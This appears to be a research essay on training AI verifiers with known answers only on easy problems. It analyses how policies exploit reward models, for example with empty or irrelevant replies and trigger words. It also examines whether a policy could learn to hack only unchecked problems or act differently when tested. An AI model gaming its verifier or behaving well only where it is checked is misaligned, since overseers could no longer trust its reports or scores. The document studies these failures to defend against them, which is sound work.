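The difficulty gap is how much harder the judged problems are than the ones used for anchoring. Its size depends on how difficulty is measured, and different measures may not agree. Sun and colleagues used the difficulty levels given in MATH, ProcessBench uses the source of the problem, and *Variation in Verification* uses success rates.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used a model from educational testing in which the chance that a solver of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

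P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units lower has a 12% chance. When every model has attempted every question, ranking questions by this difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by average success rate.

The difficulty estimates matched human measures poorly. Estimated difficulty had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, but −0.08 in MATH. Its correlation with answer length was 0.56 in MATH and −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Kordi and colleagues conclude that human ratings are a poor basis for studying how language models generalise. If so, an experiment that uses school grade to separate easy problems from hard ones may mislabel many of them relative to their difficulty for the model.

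They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Improvements were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the difficulty gap widened. When the gap was wide enough, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than before training. The pattern was broadly similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

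Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model gets from easy ones:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Suppose a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly with no training, 48% after training on easy questions, and 50% after training on hard questions. Training on easy questions then recovers 8 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

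For Llama-2-70b, easy questions usually recovered 70–100% of the benefit. This held for six human measures of difficulty and one based on models, though questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another. When Hase and colleagues tested college-level science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples still recovered 57%, so they too found that a wider gap weakened transfer.

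Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Hase and colleagues got their main results by putting eight or ten examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights, and even their fine-tuning used only 160 questions. Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights of models already tuned to follow instructions. This can damage abilities the models already had, which may explain why some scores fell below their starting point.

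Each measure has a weakness too. The share recovered is unstable when hard training helps little. In the example above, changing the easy-trained model's accuracy by one percentage point changes the share by ten. The groups in Kordi and colleagues' study are small for several benchmarks, with about 130 questions each for MATH and GSM8K, so differences of a few points may be noise. The study also excluded results for training and testing within the same group, which makes it hard to say how much any training could have improved performance on the hardest questions.

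The larger limitation is that both studies test solvers, not verifiers. Solving and judging are related, since the models in *Variation in Verification* judged better on problems they could solve. But Sun and colleagues' argument depends on the possibility that judging transfers better than solving, and we can't determine whether it does from results for solvers.

One of Hase and colleagues' methods comes close to verification. They trained a linear classifier to score each answer choice from the model's internal state and picked the choice with the highest score. The classifier ranks answers to a single question, much as an outcome reward model ranks solutions, although it is given no reasoning to check. They report that their findings also held for this method.

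None of these measures directly captures how hard a solution is to check. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding it, as with factoring. Disagreement among expert annotators, as in ProcessBench, may be a better measure of difficulty for verifiers because it reflects how hard the solution itself is to judge.

### Extending the anchors in stages

If calibration transfers best between problems of similar difficulty, developers might extend the anchors to harder problems gradually. They would train a verifier on labelled problems, use it with extra checking to label slightly harder ones, train it on those labels, and repeat.

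For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score mathematical proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting a low score and inventing a flaw to justify it, so experts also scored its analyses, and the team trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real. This second check, which they call meta-verification, is easier than finding a flaw unaided.

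As the policy improved and its errors became subtler, human labelling took longer. The team therefore automated it:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes m further checks of whether the flaw is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
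4. If no check confirms any flaw, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no rate of agreement in their account of the procedure.

Extra analyses help only with flaws that the verifier has some chance of noticing. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the probability that 64 analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If the chance is 1%, that probability rises to 53%. A verifier that always notices one flaw in ten and never notices the other nine also has an average detection rate of 10%, but 64 analyses would miss 90% of the flaws, the same share as one analysis.

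Blind spots also make labelling errors compound. Suppose 20% of the policy's proofs are valid at one level of difficulty, and the procedure passes all of these and 10% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, 200 valid and 80 flawed ones get a positive label, so 29% of the positive labels are wrong. At the next level, only 10% of proofs are valid. With the same rate of missed flaws, 47% of the positive labels would be wrong because valid proofs are rarer. If training on the earlier false labels has also doubled the rate of missed flaws, 64% would be wrong.

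Random labelling errors need not build up like this, since training on many examples tends to average them out. The danger is a type of flaw that the verifier consistently overlooks, because each round then gives it more examples of that flaw labelled as valid. In Shao and colleagues' system, the policy starts each round from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills, so the policy and verifier quite likely share blind spots.

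Human experts graded the final system's best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. This is somewhat reassuring, because a verifier that had become badly wrong would probably not have trained a model to write such good proofs. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 of the system's checks, and the system typically found the genuine flaws in its proofs of the others.

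But these are the best proofs from a long search, so we can't tell from them how often the verifier accepted a flawed proof during training. Some of the paper's other evidence is circular. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the model that assigned those scores had also supplied part of the training reward.

Combining two labelling methods with different weaknesses can filter out some of each method's errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimates and a larger language model agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the larger model's labels. But Monte Carlo estimates need known answers, so this filter can't extend the anchors to open problems.

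Labels for harder problems can also be too noisy to be worth adding. Hase and colleagues ran an experiment in which they deliberately mislabelled twice as large a share of hard questions as of easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard ones. Each new stage therefore has to produce fairly accurate labels to be more useful than additional easy data.

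Developers can check this by having experts grade a random sample of the proofs that the procedure labels as valid. If the experts find no flaws in 100 such proofs, the true share of flawed ones is probably below 3%. The sample has to come from the newest and hardest stage, because labels that are accurate at one stage may not be at the next. The proofs may eventually become too hard for experts to grade reliably, which would leave no independent check on the labels.

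## Whether transfer survives training against the verifier

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring solutions, including any wrong ones that the verifier overrates. A verifier can therefore rank solutions to hard problems well in a test and still steer a policy towards wrong answers.

### Choosing from more and more solutions

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 2% of the time. The verifier scores the correct solutions 0.90 and nearly all of the wrong ones 0.20. But 1% of the policy's solutions contain a mistake the verifier misses, and it scores these 0.95. The table shows what best-of-N selection would choose.

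| | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2% | 24% | 8% |
| Overrated wrong solution | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| Other wrong solution | 97% | 61% | 0.04% |
| Average score of the choice | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The choice is correct if at least one of the N solutions is correct and none is overrated. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ − 0.97ᴺ, which peaks at 39% when N is about 54 and then falls, while the average score keeps rising.

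The verifier's AUROC on this problem is 0.99, because it overrates only about 1% of the wrong solutions. A test on 50 of the policy's solutions would include no overrated ones about 60% of the time.

Easier problems are safer because they need fewer samples. If the policy were right 70% of the time and the verifier still overrated 1% of its solutions, the top-rated of four solutions would be right 95% of the time, and there would be little reason to sample more. On the hard problem, it takes 35 samples to have an even chance of finding a correct solution, and by then there is a 30% chance that the policy has produced an overrated one.

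Accuracy falls at large N only because the overrated solutions score higher than the correct ones. If both scored 0.90 and ties broke at random, accuracy would rise towards 67% and stay there. Accuracy at large N therefore depends on which solutions get the very highest scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a theoretical result with the same implication. The accuracy that an imperfect verifier can deliver depends on how many correct solutions it accepts when it accepts almost no wrong ones, and tests with few samples can't predict that accuracy.

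In reinforcement learning, the policy changes too. A GRPO group of eight would include an overrated solution about 8% of the time. If the other seven were ordinary wrong solutions, the overrated solution's advantage would be √7, or about 2.65, the same as a lone correct solution's. At first, correct solutions would get this advantage about twice as often. But once both kinds are common, they appear in the same groups. In a group with only those two kinds, the correct solutions score lower and get negative advantages.

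The best-known early study of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which used a second learned reward model as a stand-in for true quality. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found larger reward models delay the eventual decline in true quality but do not prevent it. It also cites later work by Coste and colleagues, who linked overoptimisation to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For a verifier trained on easy problems, solutions to hard problems are unlike the training data.

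### Process reward models as rewards

Tiwari and colleagues used PRM scores as the reward on problems that the policy almost never solved. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, once against Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B and once against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The PRMs were fixed, so exploitation was the only one of the three channels of drift that could operate.

With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only a sentence saying it would solve them step by step. The reward in this run was the minimum step score, and a single step that makes no mathematical claim contains no error to lower the score. The Qwen PRM had located errors much better than the other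 open PRMs in the ProcessBench comparison above.

Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing their mathematics, to find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on phrasing. The rest didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

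Several other experiments found that policies exploit PRMs in simple ways:

- In *Stop Summation* (2025), some policies learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.
- In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy that had failed a problem appended a different problem with its solution, and received full reward.
- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies exploited both a PRM trained on labels and one trained without them, though the second held out substantially longer. In one later run the trivial responses disappeared, but the policy learned to put its whole solution into one long step.

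These results show that PRMs can fail badly as rewards, but they are weak evidence that errors are concentrated on unanchored items. An empty reply is wrong on an easy problem too, and one comparison with a known answer would reveal the error. PRM rewards can also fail on easy problems, as in a run listed by Gupta and Joshi in which a policy trained on PRM scores fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K.

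*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a result closer to the best-of-N example. Its PRM was trained on 10,000 attempts at a task. As the policy trained against the PRM, the score it gave the policy on validation tasks kept rising, but the policy's success rate peaked and then fell.

A 100-step run can be too short to show whether a verifier is safe. In *ScalePRM*, policies reached the maximum reward from two PRMs within 50–100 steps, but training against an ORM went smoothly until step 400 and then suddenly collapsed. *Stop Summation* reports a collapse at step 365 in a run that gave process rewards double weight.

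### Which errors do the damage

The number of errors a verifier makes does not determine what happens in training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where the researchers could control every error in the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier but 0.6% when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing a trigger word, "python". When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

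The loss depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger earned. This gives a reason to expect more trouble on hard problems, even if the policy starts out using the trigger equally often on easy and hard ones. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, a trigger that always works adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, it adds 0.9.

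Random errors are usually less harmful because the policy cannot learn to produce them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared overgenerous, noisy and overly strict verifiers in their access-control experiment. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. Ties count half, so the measure is much like 1 − AUROC. They then trained a policy of about 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps, from a starting score of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

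| Verifier | Selection error | Steps with no learning signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant reasons | 0.208 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only for missing reasons | 0.132 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.143 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.308 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 137 | 0.714 |
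| Uses rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |

The verifier with a missing rule was far too strict. By the end of training, its scores were more than 0.3 below the true ones. The policies trained against it still did about as well as those trained on exact rewards, because it ranked most explanations correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

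They estimated β at 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. They conclude that, for a given amount of ranking error, verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, and both values of β were much smaller.

The conclusion depends on the last term of the formula. The verifier that checks only for missing reasons and the one with 15% random errors have almost the same selection error and did similar damage. The first did that damage in half as many useful steps, because the policy soon earned full reward on many of its explanations. So overgenerous verifiers did more damage per useful step, but heavy noise left the policy just as inaccurate overall.

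Other evidence is mixed on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm. Rad and colleagues tested rewards on programming tasks, keeping the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions the same. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false acceptances, 16.0% when most were false rejections, and 20.8% with clean rewards. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K in which false rejections did more harm.

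None of these experiments separates easy items from hard ones. They suggest that the danger on unanchored items depends on whether the verifier's errors there are mostly false acceptances, and whether the policy can learn to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### When the same model writes and judges

Training the verifier alongside the policy can correct the verifier's errors, but it can also cause new failures. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash and colleagues used Cohere's Command R7B as both policy and verifier, and trained it to follow instructions such as word limits and required keywords. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist of requirements, and the reward depended on how many of them Command R7B judged its own response to have met.

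Dash and colleagues measured true performance with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while the reward rose. They describe this pattern as consistent with "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier comes to approve almost everything.

When the untrained policy served as a frozen verifier, accuracy was 73.8% after 200 steps, so training neither helped nor hurt. This suggests that much of the 19-point fall came from changes in the verifier, although the runs had different lengths. In Chen and Pan's image generator, by contrast, most of the damage occurred even with a frozen judge. When GPT-OSS-20B, a better verifier, replaced the untrained policy as the frozen verifier, accuracy reached 82.4% in the same 200 steps.

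Dash and colleagues added three safeguards to the shared model:

- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on responses whose correct judgements are known.
- **Replay.** It trains on judgements of its own recent responses, using its repeated votes as labels when they are clear enough.
- **A penalty.** Training discourages "yes" votes on responses that did not pass every requirement, leaving out requirements that received no such votes.

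They tested combinations of these in runs of 100 steps.

| Training | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples and penalty of weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples and penalty of weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled examples, penalty and replay | 76.27% |
| The same, with eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

Dash and colleagues report no run with labelled examples but no penalty, so we can't tell how much the examples helped on their own. The examples and penalty together raised the score by 0.9 to 1.7 points, or roughly five to nine prompts out of 541. The further gain from replay was also only a few prompts. Replay doesn't add anchors, since its labels come from the verifier's own votes.

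The full set of safeguards gained 3.1 points, but these runs were a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would still work at step 400. They also don't test transfer from easy to hard problems, because Dash and colleagues did not choose the labelled examples by difficulty.

### A collapse in the other direction

A verifier can also collapse by rejecting everything. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on MATH problems without using any known answers, so every problem was unanchored. It started from TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which treats the policy's most common answer as correct. As training makes the policy's answers more alike, it also reinforces any mistake that most of them share. In one run, the share of solutions that received the right reward fell from about 95% to 80%.

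They then combined TTRL with PAG, a method in which one model solves a problem, checks its solution and revises it if the check fails. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier came to reject almost every solution, whether correct or wrong, and the accuracy of the final answers fell from about 45% to almost zero.

Pan and colleagues blame the verifier's training examples. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while the others fail in many different ways, so the verifier learned mostly from examples labelled wrong. An uneven mix also rewards a verifier for always giving the same verdict. A verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time if 80% of the examples are labelled wrong, but only half the time if the two labels are equally common.

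CoVerRL trains the verifier on equal numbers of judgements labelled correct and wrong. The positive examples come from the majority answer and the negative ones from the least common answer. The policy trains on a problem only if the verifier approves most of the majority solutions it checks. CoVerRL did not collapse, but it used GRPO, while the combination that collapsed used PPO, so the comparison doesn't establish that balancing the labels alone prevented the collapse.

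With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the policy's first answers were right on 69.0% of MATH500 problems when the verifier was also trained, compared with 64.6% when it was not. During training, the share of wrong majority answers that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct ones it discarded stayed at about 5%.

The paper also allows a rough comparison across levels of difficulty. After training, the Qwen3 verifier's accuracy on its own solutions was 81.2% on MATH500, 64.4% on AMC (an easier competition than AIME) and 48.9% on AIME 2024. This looks like poor transfer, but the policy was right on only 9.8% of AIME attempts, so most of the solutions there were wrong, and wrong solutions are the ones this verifier misjudges most. If we assume that each verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions on every benchmark, the reported accuracies imply that it rejects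 these shares of wrong ones:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 49% | 53% |

On this estimate, verifiers trained on MATH rejected wrong solutions about as often on harder problems, with no consistent decline as difficulty increased. This supports transfer somewhat, although the 95% figure is an assumption and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. But the Qwen3 verifier would still accept more than half of the wrong AIME solutions, and only about 16% of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

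### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments tracks a verifier's errors separately on anchored and unanchored items during training, and no published run seems to. That comparison would test the dispute most directly. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from tests on fixed sets of outputs. They add that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far such tests understate the false acceptances a policy can exploit.

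The nearest result comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor, who found no hacking of their frozen judge over 100 steps. In their run on hard problems, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers held steady. But because the judge was frozen, these results don't show whether co-training makes a verifier drift.

Researchers could test this by co-training a policy and verifier on all five levels of MATH, using known answers to anchor the verifier only on levels 1 to 3. At regular intervals, they would measure the share of wrong solutions the verifier accepts at each level, both on a fixed set and on the policy's latest solutions. A second run would use the same number of known answers spread across all levels. If false acceptances on hard problems rose much more in the first run than in the second, the missing anchors would be the likely cause. A similar rise in both would point to the difficulty of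 the problems or a general weakness in the verifier.

This would not require many labels. With 200 wrong solutions at each checkpoint, each from a different problem, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 10% to 20%. But they would need to repeat the training runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against a judge on MATH collapsed for five of ten random seeds.

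## Whether a policy can learn which problems have known answers

A policy that trains on both anchored and unanchored problems might learn to write sound solutions where a known answer would expose a mistake and to exploit the verifier everywhere else. Accuracy on the anchored problems would stay high, but developers could infer little from it about the others. Co-training would not fix the verifier either, because the policy would rarely make the mistakes that the verifier overrates on problems where a known answer could correct it.

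Call a solution hacked if it earns a high score from the verifier without being right. Training can produce this split under three conditions:

1. The problem itself carries some cue to whether it is anchored.
2. Hacking earns less than honest work on anchored problems and more on unanchored ones.
3. Training lasts long enough for the policy's behaviour on the two kinds of problem to separate.

The policy doesn't need to intend anything or have a concept of a known answer. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well in one context more probable in similar contexts. Suppose a policy chooses between an honest and a hacked solution, with a separate adjustable weight for each context. If h is the probability of hacking in context c, training changes the log-odds of hacking there at the rate

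(share of problems in c) × h(1 − h) × (reward for hacking in c − reward for honest work in c)

The first two factors are positive, so the sign of the last one determines whether hacking grows. If a cue divides the problems into two contexts, hacking can grow in one while it shrinks in the other. A language model uses the same weights for all problems, so honest behavior learned on anchored problems should partly carry over to the rest and make the split harder to learn than this mathematical model implies.

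### Difficulty as a cue

When developers anchor only easy problems, a policy can use difficulty to predict which problems have known answers. In Sun and colleagues' setup, a policy that could distinguish level 3 problems from level 4 problems could identify every problem with a known answer. Other training sets probably show this pattern less sharply, because known answers exist mainly for problems that people can solve. The relevant difficulty is therefore difficulty for people, which can differ a good deal from difficulty for models.

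Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple models, usually linear, that predict a property of the input from a network's internal activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to 60 language models, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the two put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

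The best probe reached a correlation of 0.88 on AMC competition problems and 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems, where difficulty ratings come from people's results. On GSM8K, where ratings come from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. A probe on a model with half a billion parameters still reached 0.84 on AMC, so the signal doesn't require a large model. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best over many layers and positions. Lugoloobi and Russell report no controls for prompt length or topic.

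In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained probes for three models on DeepMath, a set of math problems rated by difficulty. They controlled for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, and also applied the probes to MATH500 without retraining them.

| Model | DeepMath | DeepMath with controls | MATH500 | AUROC on MATH500, levels 1–2 against 4–5 |
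|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The controls removed at least half of each correlation, and nearly all of it for the first model. This weakens the claim that these models represent difficulty itself. It matters less for whether a policy can tell which problems are anchored, because the policy can also use length and topic. If most anchored problems are short algebra exercises and most unanchored ones are long counting problems, the policy can separate them without estimating difficulty.

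The lower correlations on MATH500 are also less reassuring than they look, because the probes had to generalize to a new set of problems, whereas a policy would learn the cue on the same problems where it could exploit it.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated about 4,000 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages and fitted probes to four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations averaged 0.80–0.85 when a probe was trained and tested in the same language, and 0.76–0.78 when the languages differed, so the probes relied on more than particular English words. But translation keeps a problem's topic, its numbers and, roughly, its length relative to other problems, and these could still explain much of the correlation.

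A model's activations can also predict its success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

The difficulty signal can survive reinforcement learning. In a single run, Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems and fitted new probes after each step. The AMC probes stayed about as accurate or improved, but the GSM8K probes lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. The signal persisted even though the policy had nothing to gain by hacking the hard problems, since every training problem had a known answer.

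### Having the information and using it

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Civelli and colleagues say this about their results, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) gives a similar warning about its difficulty probes.

Two other studies show that information probes can read from a model's activations may have little effect on what the model does. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read the constraints of a task from the activations of a type of recurrent network. Removing the directions that the probes relied on had little effect on performance, or about as much as removing random directions. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether proposed answers to planning problems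 were valid. The models were right 50% of the time, while probes on their activations were right 66% of the time.

Lugoloobi and Russell tested this more directly by pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's direction. Pushing towards "easy" made the model's answers shorter and more accurate on MATH500. In one example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, while the modified one solved the problem. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but stopping a model from repeating itself doesn't show that it normally uses difficulty to decide how to answer. They also report no comparison with a random direction.

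Lee and colleagues strengthened or weakened selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and measured the change in predicted difficulty with a separately trained probe. In the Llama model, pushing the selected heads towards "easy" lowered the prediction by 0.27, compared with 0.06 for other heads of similar activity and almost no change for random heads. Pushing towards "hard" barely changed the prediction. In Qwen, pushing towards "easy" lowered the prediction by 0.14 with the selected heads and by 0.37 with random heads.

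The interventions also made answers longer in some models and shorter in others. None of these experiments tested whether a policy would hack problems it represents as hard. The probe studies therefore support the first condition but do not show whether training would teach a policy to use the cue.

### How many known answers it takes to deter hacking

The second condition depends on the rewards. Suppose an honest solution earns 1 on an anchored problem and 0.7 on an unanchored one, while a hacked solution earns 0 and 1. Hacking then loses 1 on anchored problems and gains 0.3 on the others. If a share a of problems is anchored and the policy has no cue, hacking changes its average reward by

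0.3(1 − a) − a = 0.3 − 1.3a

This is positive until a reaches 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Above that share, honest work pays better everywhere.

Now suppose a cue marks 90% of the unanchored problems as unanchored, and also 10% of the anchored ones by mistake. Of all problems, a share 0.9(1 − a) is marked and unanchored, and a share 0.1a is marked and anchored. Hacking every marked problem changes the average reward by

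0.3 × 0.9(1 − a) − 0.1a = 0.27 − 0.37a

This stays positive until a reaches about 73%. On the unmarked problems, the same calculation gives 0.03 − 0.93a, which turns negative at about 3%. When a is between 3% and 73%, the highest-reward policy hacks the marked problems and solves the others honestly.

If half of the problems were anchored, that policy would hack 90% of the unanchored problems but only 10% of the anchored ones. Developers who measured accuracy only on anchored problems would see a small fraction of the hacking.

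Weaker cues also matter. The table gives the share of problems that developers must anchor before hacking stops being worthwhile on marked problems. The AUROC column assumes that the cue is normally distributed with equal variance for anchored and unanchored problems.

| Unanchored problems marked | Anchored problems marked | AUROC of cue | Share to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cue | no cue | 0.50 | 23% |
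| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 31% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.77 | 41% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.88 | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.97 | 73% |

Lee and colleagues' probes separated easy from hard MATH500 problems with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.78, which corresponds to shares of roughly 31–42%. A policy could do better because it would train on the problems in question and could combine several cues.

GRPO can further raise the share of problems that developers must anchor. If the verifier gave every honest solution to an unanchored problem exactly 0.7 and every hacked one 1, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would make the gain of 0.3 count as much as the loss of 1. Developers would then have to anchor 50% of the problems with no cue and 90% with the strongest cue in the table. A larger penalty on anchored problems would not help by itself, because GRPO would rescale it too. Developers would have to give more weight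 to the updates from those problems.

The digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that random audits can work when the policy has no cue about which responses will be audited. They chose which accepted responses to audit only after the policy had written them, so the policy could not tell from the prompt whether an audit would follow. Every prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass the verifier if copied. With no audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final policy's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses prevented this almost as well as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. They gave each audited error four times the weight so that auditing less would not weaken the average penalty.

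In another experiment, Moya and colleagues fixed in advance which responses they could audit. A very small neural network chose from a list of responses to each prompt. Its final error rate remained high when the audits covered only a small share of its initial errors, and fell close to zero when they covered more. This resembles anchoring a fixed set of problems, although the limit applied to responses rather than whole problems.

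### Whether training separates the two behaviours

No published experiment appears to train a policy on a mix of anchored and unanchored problems and compare how often it hacks each kind, although a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. Researchers could run one by taking problems with known answers and withholding some of the answers. The first run would anchor a random third of the problems. The second would anchor the same problems but add a harmless label to their prompts, and the last would anchor only the easiest third. If hacking were equally common on both kinds of problem in the first run but not in the second, the policy must have learned to use the label. The last run would show whether difficulty has a similar effect.

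Such runs would have to be long, because in the simple two-context model, hacking takes much longer to become common when it starts out rarer. A policy that begins by hacking 0.1% of the time takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that begins at 1%. A short run without a split would therefore be weak evidence that a longer run would not produce one.

The nearest indirect evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Further capability training can increase this awareness. It is relevant here because tests, like anchored problems, have results that someone can check.

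*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe separated test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use in all six open-weight models studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. The AUROC was above 0.7 at each model's best layer. If prompts revealed equally well which problems were anchored, developers in the example above would have to anchor about 35% of the problems instead of 23%.

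This evidence supports the first condition more than the third. Test prompts often have a recognisable style, but an anchored problem may look just like an unanchored one. A rise in awareness also doesn't show that behaviour changed. A measure that counts explicit mentions of testing can rise because a model writes more about its situation, even if it recognises tests no better than before. Models that do adapt their behaviour to signs of a test make safety evaluations less reliable.

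### Whether honest solving is easier to learn

Defenders of transfer can argue that solving every problem honestly is a simpler policy than hacking only the unanchored ones, which requires learning how to solve problems, how to hack, and when to do each. The same weights also handle every problem, so practice at solving easy problems honestly should make honest solutions to hard ones more likely.

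This is plausible for problems the policy can solve. On harder problems, a hack may be much easier to learn than a correct solution. For example, Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned within 100 steps to write a single empty sentence.

The policy may not need to distinguish problems with known answers from those without, either. It could follow the rule "solve the problem if possible, and otherwise write something plausible" on every problem and still hack mostly hard ones, because those are where it gets stuck. The rule loses no reward on anchored problems, since a failed attempt would score zero anyway. So the argument from simplicity gives some reason to expect that a policy won't hack problems it could solve, but a much weaker reason to expect that it won't bluff when it can't solve them.

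### Matching the anchors to the hard problems

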